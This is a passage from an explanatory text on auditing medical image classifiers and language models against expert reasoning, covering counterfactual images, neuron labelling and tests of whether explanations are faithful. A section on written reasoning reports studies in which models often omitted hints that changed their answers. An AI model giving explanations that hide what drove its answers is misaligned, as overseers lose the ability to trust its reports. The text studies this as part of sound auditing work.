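| Context dependent | Right | High coverage, low share inside | A streetcar, with the tracks highlighted as well |
| Confuser | Wrong | High overlap | A moped that the model classified as a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High share inside, low coverage | A shopping cart holding two dogs, classified as a whippet |
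| Distractor | Wrong | Low overlap | A moped near a church, classified as a church |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High coverage, low share inside | A trailer truck beside a field, classified as a harvester |

The image with scores of 0.40 and 0.80 would be a sufficient subset if the prediction was right and an insufficient subset if it was wrong.

These definitions use only "high" and "low", so auditors have to choose the cut-offs, preferably before they see the results. They also need a rule for images that fit two patterns. Overlap over union can never exceed either of the other scores, so it is low whenever one of them is low. A correct prediction based on a small part of a mole therefore fits both "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context". Auditors could solve this by reserving the context pattern for images on which all three scores are low.

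Someone also has to decide which pixels count as the model's region, because a heat map gives every pixel a score. With LIME, Boggust and colleagues kept the five patches that most raised the predicted class's score. For small moles, this could make the share of the region inside the mole misleadingly low. If two patches cover the whole mole, the other three must lie on healthy skin, whatever the classifier relied on.

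### One dermatologist's half hour

Boggust and colleagues tried the method with a dermatologist, who spent 30 minutes looking at examples of each pattern. The classifier sorted skin lesions into malignant and benign with a balanced accuracy of 82%, and the expert regions were outlines of the lesions.

The dermatologist began to trust the classifier after seeing the human-aligned images. The context-dependent ones, where the highlighted region included surrounding skin, were more interesting than worrying, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a lesion and the classifier was perhaps detecting changes there that people miss. But many of the classifier's decisions, right and wrong, seemed to depend on distant skin or on artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign images. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few of these, but after seeing how many there were,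 said, "I would discard the model."

Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone looking at random images might have missed the problem or not realised how common it was. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The rule of keeping five patches may also have inflated the count. The artefacts are better evidence than the count because anyone can confirm from the dataset that these artefacts appear only in benign images.

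Mismatches can also come from errors in the expert regions. In another case study, a machine-learning researcher used the same patterns on beer reviews in which people had marked the relevant sentences. Some mismatches came from incomplete or incorrect markings, which the researcher had never noticed when reading the same reviews unsorted.

### What location leaves out

Two melanoma classifiers could both score 1.0 on all three measures even if one treats dark pigment as a sign of cancer and the other as a sign of health. The scores reflect where the evidence is, but not whether it counts for or against cancer. Some evidence also has no specific location. A pink tint from the lighting affects every pixel, and skin texture may extend across the whole picture.

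DeGrave, Cai and colleagues ran into these limits when they audited five skin-cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from May 2023. They first applied three popular saliency methods, one of which took about an hour of computing per image. They could conclude only that the classifier they examined may focus on the lesion, and even that depended on the method. They then turned to counterfactual images. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023.

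### Making counterfactual images

DeGrave and colleagues made their counterfactual images, which are pictures altered so that the prediction changes, by training two neural networks against each other. A generator alters photographs, and a discriminator tries to tell the altered ones from real ones. Training pushes the generator to meet three conditions:

1. The altered image looks real to the discriminator.
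2. The classifier's output for the altered image is close to a chosen target. The team divided outputs from 0 to 1 into ten bins, so a request for the top bin means an output of about 0.95.
3. The generator can turn the altered image back into the original, which keeps it recognisable as the same lesion. If the original image x has an output in bin c, then G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x for any other bin c′.

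The generator minimises a weighted sum of its failures on these conditions:

loss = L_real + L_target + 3·L_return.

The team chose the weight of 3 by judgement. The method's original developers had used 100, and the team lowered it until people could see the changes while the image still resembled the original. A higher weight makes the changes fainter, so a reviewer may miss them.

For each photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other. If the generator slightly blurs everything it makes, both versions are blurry, so the dermatologists won't mistake the blur for part of the classifier's logic.

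The generator might also change features that the classifier doesn't use. In the original method, the discriminator compared altered images with real images that had received the same prediction, which rewarded the generator for adding anything typical of those images. DeGrave and colleagues made the discriminator compare altered images with real images regardless of their prediction. To test this change, they trained a classifier on images without a red dot, so it would not have learned to use one, and then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The original method altered the dot, which would have misled an auditor, but the new version did not.

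An auditor needs the classifier itself to do this, because training the generator uses the classifier's gradients. Two of the audited classifiers were phone apps, and the team extracted the networks from the installation files. Several other developers declined to share theirs. Each of the ten generators, one per combination of classifier and image type, took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

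### How the dermatologists annotated the pairs

The five classifiers were:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic classifier known for "dermatologist-level" performance.
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier from 2018, a later version of which gained approval for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, the two phone apps.
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

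The team used the classifiers to separate melanomas from harmless look-alikes. None performed satisfactorily on the only test set known not to overlap with their training data.

DeGrave and colleagues used 100 dermoscopic images, taken with an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and 92 clinical images, which are ordinary photographs. Each image had to yield a convincing pair of benign and malignant versions for all five classifiers, making 960 pairs in total. The two versions had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and either dermatologist could reject an image for visible artefacts.

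Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, independently annotated every pair, noting which image looked more like a melanoma and what differed between the two. They saw the pairs in random order and did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had called malignant.

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped similar descriptions, so "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could pick an attribute from the list or type a new one. This kept the answers comparable without limiting the dermatologists to attributes chosen in advance. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

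The team counted how often the dermatologists noted each attribute and in which version it was stronger. It assigned a direction only when one version won at least twice as often as the other. An attribute that was stronger in the malignant version of 40 pairs and the benign version of 15 would count as a malignant signal, whereas 25 against 15 would count as neither. (These numbers are invented.)

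### Which attributes matched dermatological practice

The team reviewed the literature and consulted two board-certified dermatologists to learn how dermatologists use each attribute. This part of the expert reference had to come after the annotation, which supplied the attributes, so hindsight could have biased it. Blinding the annotators limits that risk, because they recorded the differences without knowing how the classifier had responded to them.

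| Attribute | How the classifiers used it | How dermatologists see it |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Malignant |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Malignant |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant for DeepDerm and both phone apps, on dermoscopic images | Malignant |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, mostly for SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
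| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Possible sign of age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones | Not an established sign, though it may show where on the body the lesion is |
| Prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign, though they may reflect body site, age or sun exposure |
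| Pinker surroundings | Varied by classifier | Not an established sign, and probably an effect of lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant on clinical images | Not an established sign, and possibly shadow, camera settings or skin tone |

The classifiers mostly used features of the lesion as dermatologists do, but differed from them in how they used the surrounding skin. Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference between paired images for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm used pigmentation in the wrong direction only on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data.

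Darker surrounding skin is the most worrying attribute on the list. It was the second most common difference in the clinical images and was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images all showed light skin. The generator cannot separate skin tone from lighting, so DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which mattered. They point out that either could harm patients with dark skin, because manufacturers often tune cameras to render light skin well.

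The hair and the grooves are harder to judge. A lesion's location on the body may be useful information, and a classifier that infers it from hair is not obviously wrong. But a shaved patient would then get a different prediction for the same lesion. DeGrave and colleagues call the relevance of these attributes debatable, which seems right, and call only lighting and colour balance "almost certainly undesirable".

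DeGrave and colleagues also examined individual errors. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as melanoma because it was dark and had an atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have had it biopsied for the same reasons, so they did not disagree with Scanoma's logic even though its prediction was wrong. Scanoma got another harmless lesion wrong partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves, which is not a reason a dermatologist would give.

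The dermatologists' answers to the first question, which image looked more like a melanoma, gave an overall measure of their agreement with each classifier. Cohen's kappa was highest for Scanoma on both types of image, though other classifiers were more accurate. Kappa was below zero for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, meaning that the dermatologists tended to pick the version ModelDerm had classified as benign.

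The counts do not directly measure how much an attribute affects the classifier. An attribute may also have a high count because it occurs in many images, because the generator can change it easily, or because dermatologists can see it easily. A shortcut that appears in few images, such as a sticking plaster, could go unnoticed, as could a pattern that people have no word for.

### Confirming one finding by shifting the colour

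DeGrave and colleagues wanted to confirm the attributes by changing them one at a time in real images. This was impossible for most attributes, because no reliable tool can, for example, remove an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. They could change colour, so they shifted the colour of each of the 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in various directions, including towards pink, and recorded how the outputs changed.

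Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, the same directions as in the dermatologists' annotations. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is strong evidence for that one attribute, because the test used neither the generator nor the dermatologists. It also supports attributing "pinker surroundings" to lighting, since the color shift resembles a camera's white balance correction.

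The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm the most. Counting how often experts note a difference is therefore not a reliable way to measure how much it affects a classifier.

### StylEx and the interdisciplinary panel

The dermatologists often had to separate several changes in one pair. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) used StylEx, a generator that changes one attribute at a time. They applied it to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays.

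StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator whose internal settings, or coordinates, tend to control separate visual features. One might control the width of a blood vessel and another the brightness of the background. Lang and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier for the task.
2. Train the generator to reproduce each image so that the copy looks like the original and also gets nearly the same response from the classifier. This forces the generator to preserve subtle details that the classifier uses.
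3. Increase and decrease each coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, and record how the classifier's prediction changes.
4. Rank the coordinates by the share of images in which the prediction moves by more than 0.15, and keep the top ones.
5. Show experts a set of images with one coordinate turned up and then down.

Lang and colleagues discarded coordinates that raised the prediction in some cases and lowered it in others, because these often produced unrealistic images. The experts might therefore never see a visual feature whose effect changes direction from case to case. Distance from the hospital worked this way in the invented welfare benefit from "Choosing an explanation and testing whether it is faithful", where living far away counted for some applicants and against others.

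The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, specialists in how people use technology, and a clinician for the type of image (an ophthalmologist for the eye photographs and a chest radiologist for the X-rays). For each attribute, the clinician suggested what visual signal had changed. The whole panel then discussed why that signal might help the classifier, looking especially for signs of bias or confounding, and listed hypotheses for further research. The prompts covered how staff and patients use the equipment, who was in the dataset, and social influences on health, as well as biology.

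Clinicians already knew some of the attributes, which gave the method a positive control. For example, StylEx produced the spoke-shaped opacities that ophthalmologists look for in cataracts. Three other attributes show what the panel could contribute.

One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outer eye. Thicker and denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and anaemia is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that sex and age were probably confounders, and that developers would have to deal with this before anyone considered using the model. The classifier also responded to less prominent blood vessels on the surface of the eye, which are a recognised sign of anaemia.

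**X-ray exposure.** The predictions of a classifier that separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays depended on the image's exposure. The panel suspected that this came from portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients and which produce images of more variable quality. The paper's results section links the abnormal prediction to darker, over-exposed images, but its abstract and discussion link it to under-exposure. The panel's explanation would fit either direction, so it is weaker than it first appears. Comparing portable with standard X-rays would test it better, and Lang and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each.

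**Eyelid pallor.** Another classifier, which predicted high HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over recent months), responded to paler eyelid margins. The panel thought the pallor might be a subtle sign of disease in the eyelids' oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. It also listed make-up, hygiene, medication and irritants as possible causes. This might be a legitimate disagreement, but it is still only a hypothesis. The section "Confirming that the model found something experts did not know" covers what it would take to establish a legitimate disagreement.

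The HbA1c classifier behind the eyelid finding was also weak, with an AUC of 0.70. Lang and colleagues said they chose classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8 so that there would be something meaningful to explain, but three others were also below that threshold, the one for low haemoglobin only slightly.

### Blinded annotation compared with panel discussion

The two dermatologists could describe a change and count how often it occurred, but their form had no question about why it might help a classifier. A blinded ophthalmologist would probably have written "more eyeliner" without explaining it. Someone had to connect make-up with sex and age, and then with anaemia, to explain why eyeliner might help a classifier.

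The panel was also good at asking where the data came from. A pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted probability of high HbA1c, even though HbA1c tends to rise with age. The panel looked into the dataset and found a likely explanation that annotation could not have revealed. The data came from an eye-screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were probably healthier than most.

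A panel that already knows what the classifier does can find a reason for almost anything. One chest X-ray classifier predicted patients' race, and a higher collarbone made it less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel connected a high collarbone with portable X-rays, which it expected to be more common among Black patients because they are admitted to hospital at a higher rate. But that would have produced the opposite result. The panel then suggested that this dataset might have an unusual mix of patients. Lang and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and left the question open, but if a higher collarbone had made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black, probably no one would have questioned the first explanation.

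The panel also had close ties to the research. It included six of the paper's authors, two of whom had helped develop the models, and all six worked for Google as employees or consultants. The two dermatologists were also authors on their study, but blinding partly protected their annotations from bias toward the results they hoped for.

| | Blinded annotation | Panel discussion |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers know | Neither the classifier nor its prediction | The task, the attribute and its effect |
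| What they produce | Counts, directions and a measure of agreement | Possible causes and ideas for further tests |
| What it costs | Many hours from a few specialists | Meetings of people from several fields |
| Main risk | Nobody asks why the attribute matters | A persuasive story for any result |

The methods would work well in sequence. Specialists could first describe each StylEx attribute without knowing the task or the direction of the effect. The set could include some coordinates that the classifier ignores, as negative controls. A panel could then discuss the attributes that the specialists described consistently, and predict the direction of each effect before seeing it. Traynis, who also sat on Lang and colleagues' panel, argued in *Explaining counterfactual images* (2023), a commentary on the dermatology audit, that physicians' readings of such images make auditing easier.

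The choice of generator depends on the images. Lang and colleagues say StylEx works well on standardised images, such as X-rays, but can struggle with clinical photographs of skin, where backgrounds, angles and lighting vary. They also found attributes that the experts could see changing but could not describe or explain.

### Checking a melanoma model's neurons against clinical criteria

Counterfactual images show what a classifier responds to, but they are a slow way to check whether it has learned everything a dermatologist would want. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) start from a list of criteria and search inside the network for each one. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI, where most of the team works.

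The method examines neurons, the units of a network that each produce a number for every image. It also uses a second model of the CLIP type, which learns from pictures with captions and can therefore measure how well a picture matches a phrase. SemanticLens works in four steps:

1. Find the images that activate a neuron most strongly, usually 30, and crop them to the relevant part.
2. Have the second model convert each crop into a list of numbers, and average the lists. The average represents what the neuron detects.
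3. Convert written descriptions of valid and spurious concepts in the same way, and measure how similar each is to the neuron's average.
4. Calculate how much each neuron contributes to the classifier's predictions.

For the comparison in step 3, the valid score of neuron k is

a_valid = max over valid concepts v of [s(v, k) − s(empty, k)],

where s is the similarity and "empty" is a description with no content, which serves as a baseline. The spurious score has the same form. Suppose a neuron's best similarity is 0.22 with any valid concept and 0.31 with "ruler", and the baseline is 0.24 (the numbers are invented). The valid score is −0.02 and the spurious score is 0.07, so the neuron probably detects rulers. A neuron with two negative scores matches nothing on either list, and a person should look at its images.

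This last group can reveal shortcuts that TCAV would miss because nobody had suspected them. In a classifier of everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues examined neurons that contributed to the class "ox" but matched none of the team's descriptions. Some detected palm trees, Indian people or watermarks, all of which often appeared in the dataset's pictures of oxen. The team then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The classifier included "ox" in its top five guesses for more than half of these pictures.

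For the melanoma model, Dreyer and colleagues took their valid concepts from the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), which dermatologists use as a guide to melanoma. They turned these into descriptions such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border", "blue-white veil" and "large lesion". A single photograph cannot show a lesion evolving, so they used "crusty surface" as a loose substitute. The spurious concepts came from earlier research and included hair, plasters, rulers, reddish skin and ink marks.

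Some neurons matched the clinical criteria, including ones for a blue-white veil and irregular streaks. Others detected rulers, a blue plaster and red skin. The model relied heavily on the plaster and red skin when it predicted that a lesion was not melanoma, and slightly more on rulers when it predicted melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues had found that a pink tint makes DeepDerm's predictions more benign. The two results support each other to some extent because the studies used different methods and models. But both studies drew on the same public archive of skin images, so the red tint may be peculiar to that archive.

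No dermatologist reviewed the neurons. Dreyer and colleagues present this as a strength, because a person could not check every neuron in a large network, and they call the second model a "semantic expert". That model was trained on images of skin lesions, but its mistakes carry over into the audit. In the team's own tests on ordinary photographs, another method of labelling neurons did somewhat better, averaging 0.59 at its best settings against 0.54 for SemanticLens. More than 218 people recruited online took part in the study, but they judged how clear and how similar the neurons' images were, again using ordinary photographs. It would be sensible to have dermatologists name a sample of the melanoma model's neurons without seeing the labels, and then compare their answers with the labels.

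Dreyer and colleagues then tried to repair the model. They removed 40 neurons that they had linked to spurious concepts, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they took out the training images that contained artefacts, added artefacts at random to the remaining images, and retrained the model. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the team added a red tint to the test images, the model with the neurons removed still lost more than 20% of its accuracy on the lesions that were not melanoma. Only retraining greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to the artefacts. The 40 neurons evidently did not account for all of the model's reliance on red skin, so an auditor who finds a "red skin" neuron should still test the whole model on reddened images.

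## Finding disagreements in language models

A language model asked whether a patient is likely to develop sepsis can explain its answer in a few paragraphs of ordinary clinical English, which a doctor can read without learning about heat maps or neurons. But the explanation is also output from the system under audit. Developers train language models on text in which experts explain things, and then on people's ratings of responses, so a model can write the explanation a good doctor would give whether or not those reasons helped produce the answer. If a doctor finds nothing to object to, the explanation is plausible, and perhaps expert-aligned, but it may still not be faithful.

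*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, argues that no checklist can establish whether a model's explanation caused its answer. A checklist verifies what the explanation states, which can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Testing for causation requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes too.

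### How faithful is written reasoning?

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers often test the chain of thought by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

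In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) found higher rates in a test of 12 reasoning models. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

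These figures depend heavily on how the researchers measure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, nearly twice its 2025 figure, and a second way of judging the same 12 models raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even at the higher average, about one explanation in six omits something that changed the answer. Hints are also an easy case because they appear in the prompt. A model that reports hints might still never mention a habit it picked up in training, such as associating one hospital's phrasing with sicker patients, because that habit appears nowhere in the prompt.

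*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested clinical explanations by ablation, which means removing something and checking whether the answer changes. Only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms that models cited affected the answer. Anatomical terms had the highest rate of any reported category, at 31.8% of 170. In one case, a model cited unusual physical features present from birth and the mother's substance use, but neither affected its answer. The terms that did affect it were heart anomalies, an underactive parathyroid gland and DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. A paediatrician would probably have accepted the physical features as a reason, since they are a well-known part of DiGeorge syndrome.

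The true rates may be somewhat higher than these. If a case mentions both a heart murmur and a heart defect, removing one leaves the other to support the same answer, so both can look unused. Auditors still have another reason to distrust repeatability, because one of the study's models, MiniMax, was highly consistent but had low faithfulness.

Auditors can apply ablation to a model's reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test on 100 medical exam questions in which the researchers remove one reasoning step at a time and run the model again. Causal density is the average share of steps whose removal changes the answer, so an explanation with five steps has a density of 0.2 if removing only one of them changes the answer. The researchers also compare how often a removal makes a correct answer wrong with how often it makes a wrong answer correct. If removals mostly make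 correct answers wrong, the steps were probably contributing something. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls a study of this design the closest existing partial solution to measuring faithfulness in medicine.

### Scoring explanations against expert criteria

Auditors also need a way to compare thousands of written explanations with an expert reference. T-FIX, which Havaldar and colleagues released in 2025 and later revised, provides one for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

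Five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists helped set the criteria. To save their time, the team had an AI research tool search the literature and draft a list of criteria for each task, with citations. The experts removed wrong or irrelevant items, added missing ones, and revised each list until they agreed on it. For example, one criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely. However, experts who edit a draft will probably keep some items they would never have written down themselves, so the final lists are weaker evidence of what the experts expected than lists they wrote unaided would be.

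A second language model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation:

1. It splits the explanation into atomic claims, each stating one fact that makes sense by itself.
2. It drops claims that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction. About 77% of claims survive.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It labels each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

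Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, and claims that were dropped or fit no group get zero. The explanation's score is the average over all n claims:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ max over groups k containing claim i of A(k),

where A(k) is the score of group k. An invented explanation of a sepsis prediction might come out like this:

| Claim | What happens to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
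| The patient is 72 | Complete match with the age criterion | 1 |
| The temperature is 38.9 °C | With the next claim, meets a criterion that needs two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| The heart rate is 110 | As above | 1 |
| Blood pressure is a bit low | Partial match, because it gives no value | 0.5 |
| The patient looks restless | Fits no criterion | 0 |
| The patient may have caught something abroad | Dropped as speculation | 0 |

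The total is 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58. Scoring in groups matters for temperature and heart rate because neither would meet the criterion alone.

The score measures what share of an explanation's claims match the criteria and does not penalise omissions, so an explanation that mentioned only the patient's age would score a perfect 1.0. The score also does not depend on whether the prediction is right. "Not at risk, because the patient is 37" gets full marks because it uses the age criterion properly. For an audit, the claims that scored zero are probably more useful than the average score, because they should include any real disagreement with the experts.

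It is less clear how well the automatic scores match those of experts. Six of the paper's authors, machine-learning doctoral students coached by the domain experts, checked 35 explanations. They rated the alignment labels 0.92 accurate on average, counting borderline labels as half right. Cohen's kappa between them was only about 0.41 for this step, though that may partly reflect how few labels they thought wrong. The domain experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims per dataset in interviews and largely agreed with the labels, but this qualitative check produced no comparable percentage. The prompts for medicine needed extra rounds of changes before the experts were satisfied. In cosmology, the experts sometimes thought GPT-5-mini too strict. When an explanation claimed that red clusters on a map indicate dense structures, for example, the model labelled the claim partially aligned, but the experts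 considered it fully aligned.

Havaldar and colleagues scored six models that they accessed in January 2026, including GPT-5.2-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a plain request for an answer and an explanation, the models' averages fell in these ranges:

| Task | Alignment score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from mass maps | 0.74–0.90 | (other measure) |
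| Classifying supernovae and similar objects | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% |
| Rating politeness | 0.83–0.89 | (other measure) |
| Naming the emotion in a comment | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% |
| Finding safe areas in gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 | (other measure) |
| Predicting cardiac arrest from heart traces | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% |

In the supernova task, the models' explanations were much like an astronomer's, but their answers were nearly always wrong. For sepsis, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate and least aligned model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least accurate and most aligned, although their accuracy differed only slightly. Within each task, most correlations between alignment and accuracy were weak or statistically insignificant. With 100 examples per task, the team had about an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Asking models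 to reason step by step or to question themselves did not reliably raise alignment.

These results do not show whether the models used the criteria they cited. A developer could probably raise a T-FIX score by training a model to recite the right criteria, without changing how it reaches its predictions.

### Right answers with faulty reasons

Physicians can also read a model's explanations one by one and count the mistakes. In 2024, Qiao Jin and colleagues did this for GPT-4V, an early model that accepted images, in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. The model answered 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and got 81.6% right, slightly more than physicians. But 35.5% of its correct answers came with a flawed rationale, which a test that marked only the final choice would have missed. The most common flaw was a wrong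 description of the image, found in 27.2% of correct answers.

GPT-4V is long out of date, and a comparable error count for a newer model is hard to find. The closest recent review seems to be in *MedGuideX* (2026), which compares GPT-5.0 with a smaller model that the research team trained on clinical guidelines. Two practising physicians compared pairs of rationales from 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model wrote which. Each physician reviewed 20 cases, with some overlap. The team concluded that its training had improved the reasoning in ways physicians could see. However, the test measured preference, and a physician can prefer one rationale to another when both are sound or both are flawed, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.0 reasons badly.

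The same study compared the models' rationales with reasoning that clinicians had written for each case. As scored by a language model, GPT-5.0's rationales included 50.8% of the clinicians' main steps and the smaller model's included 62.8%. A missing step is not necessarily a mistake, since a doctor may also reach a diagnosis by a shorter route. The format of an explanation can also affect physicians' decisions (see "How often experts detect faulty reasoning").

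Logic puzzles allow a stricter count because the correct reason is known. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from a long list of facts and rules. In some questions, the researchers left out a fact that the proof needed. At one level of difficulty, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered "not provable" to 91 of these, but it identified the missing fact in only 11% of its reasoning traces. It also wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable conclusions, claiming that conditions were missing when they were present. Because the model answered "not provable" to almost everything, most of its correct answers were not evidence of good reasoning. GPT-5.5 extracted the reasons from the traces, and the researchers checked 10% by hand.

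### Altering the case after reading the explanation

An expert who reads a model's explanation for one case can judge whether the reasons fit that case, but not whether the model would have answered differently if the case had changed. A study of industrial maintenance shows how much this limitation can matter.

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as boilers, pumps and air handlers. Each question describes conditions that would set off an alarm and asks what a technician should check. Five experts rated 27 rationales by the model mistral-large from 0 to 10 on technical knowledge and on whether a technician would think that way. Most ratings were favourable, and the team reports about 85% consensus at a threshold of 8. However, agreement between pairs of experts was low (weighted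 kappa of 0.22 to 0.28), partly because of one unusual rater.

The experts used their practical knowledge to catch some faults in the model's reasoning. In one case, a pump's motor had been running at its average speed for two hours while the pressure was off target. The rationale described the steady speed as a sign of normal operation and attributed the problem to the pressure sensors. An expert gave it 2 out of 10, explaining that the motor should have been changing speed and that the controls might have failed or been left in manual mode.

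De Silva and colleagues then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above" became "below", and added "none of the above" as an option. The original answer should no longer have followed from the rules. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the ordinary questions, still chose it 63.4% of the time and chose "none of the above" only 20.7% of the time. Each of the eight models they tested chose "none of the above" on at most 24% of the reversed questions.

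Mistral-large was not among those eight, so nobody has shown that the model whose rationales the experts liked would fail this way. Two smaller models from the same company did, keeping the old answer about half the time. Some of the old answers may have remained sensible, since a faulty pressure sensor, for example, can read too high or too low, although the team checked the reversed questions by hand. Even so, the experts rated only unaltered cases, and their ratings could not have revealed this failure, because an explanation that correctly applies "pressure above 130" reads the same whether the model compared the numbers or recognised a familiar type of alarm.

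Auditors can combine the two kinds of evidence. After an expert has judged a stated reason, they change that detail in the case and run the model again:

| | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert accepts the reason** | The model probably uses a reason that the expert shares | The reason may be decoration, and the real one is still unknown |
| **Expert rejects the reason** | A disagreement to investigate | The explanation is faulty but may say little about the model's logic |

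Before making a change, the expert should write down what the answer ought to be afterward, since some changes should make no difference. The expert can also change details that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the patient's sex or the name of the hospital. If changing one of these alters the answer, the explanation left out something that mattered.

### When the feature names are wrong

Auditors can also alter the labels on the data. In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) had language models study the errors of a simpler model, write formulas to correct them, and explain each formula. One task was to predict how much protein a test-tube reaction would produce, given the amounts of its ingredients. The usual explanation was that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, reinforce each other, which fits published biochemistry.

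The researchers then shuffled the ingredients' names and left the numbers alone. In one run, the language model again wrote a fluent explanation about NAD and spermidine, but the columns with those names now held the numbers for folinic acid and HEPES, a buffer. Better predictions did not show that the explanation was true, because the formulas still improved on the simpler model, raising R² from 0.41 to 0.49, compared with 0.65 under the correct names.

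Two people who were not domain experts later rated 100 corrections built on shuffled names, without knowing which method had produced them. They flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true features, while three language-model judges flagged between 55 and 69. Rezaei and Krishnan suggest that the human raters may have flagged too many, because only three of the original five runs had produced an inconsistent explanation. Five runs are too few to settle this, since even a true rate of 80% would produce three or fewer inconsistent explanations 26% of the time.

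The result is encouraging, but the raters had to spot a mismatch with the *true* features, so they presumably knew what those were, and auditors often don't. In the intensive-care database, for example, every intubated patient had the lowest coma score, so the column's name did not match its contents. A language model given that column would probably have written a sensible paragraph about deep coma, and a clinician who didn't know how staff filled in the database would have had little reason to object.

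### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

Auditors with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on its written reasons. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study comparing internal and written reasoning, so the evidence comes from general research on language models.

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, x. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so a person can't give it a useful name. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites x as a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

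f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term keeps the rebuilt list, x̂, close to the original, and the second pushes entries of f towards zero. Each entry of f is called a feature, which here means an internal signal rather than a data column such as age. Ideally, each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, such as female pronouns or legal language. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly.

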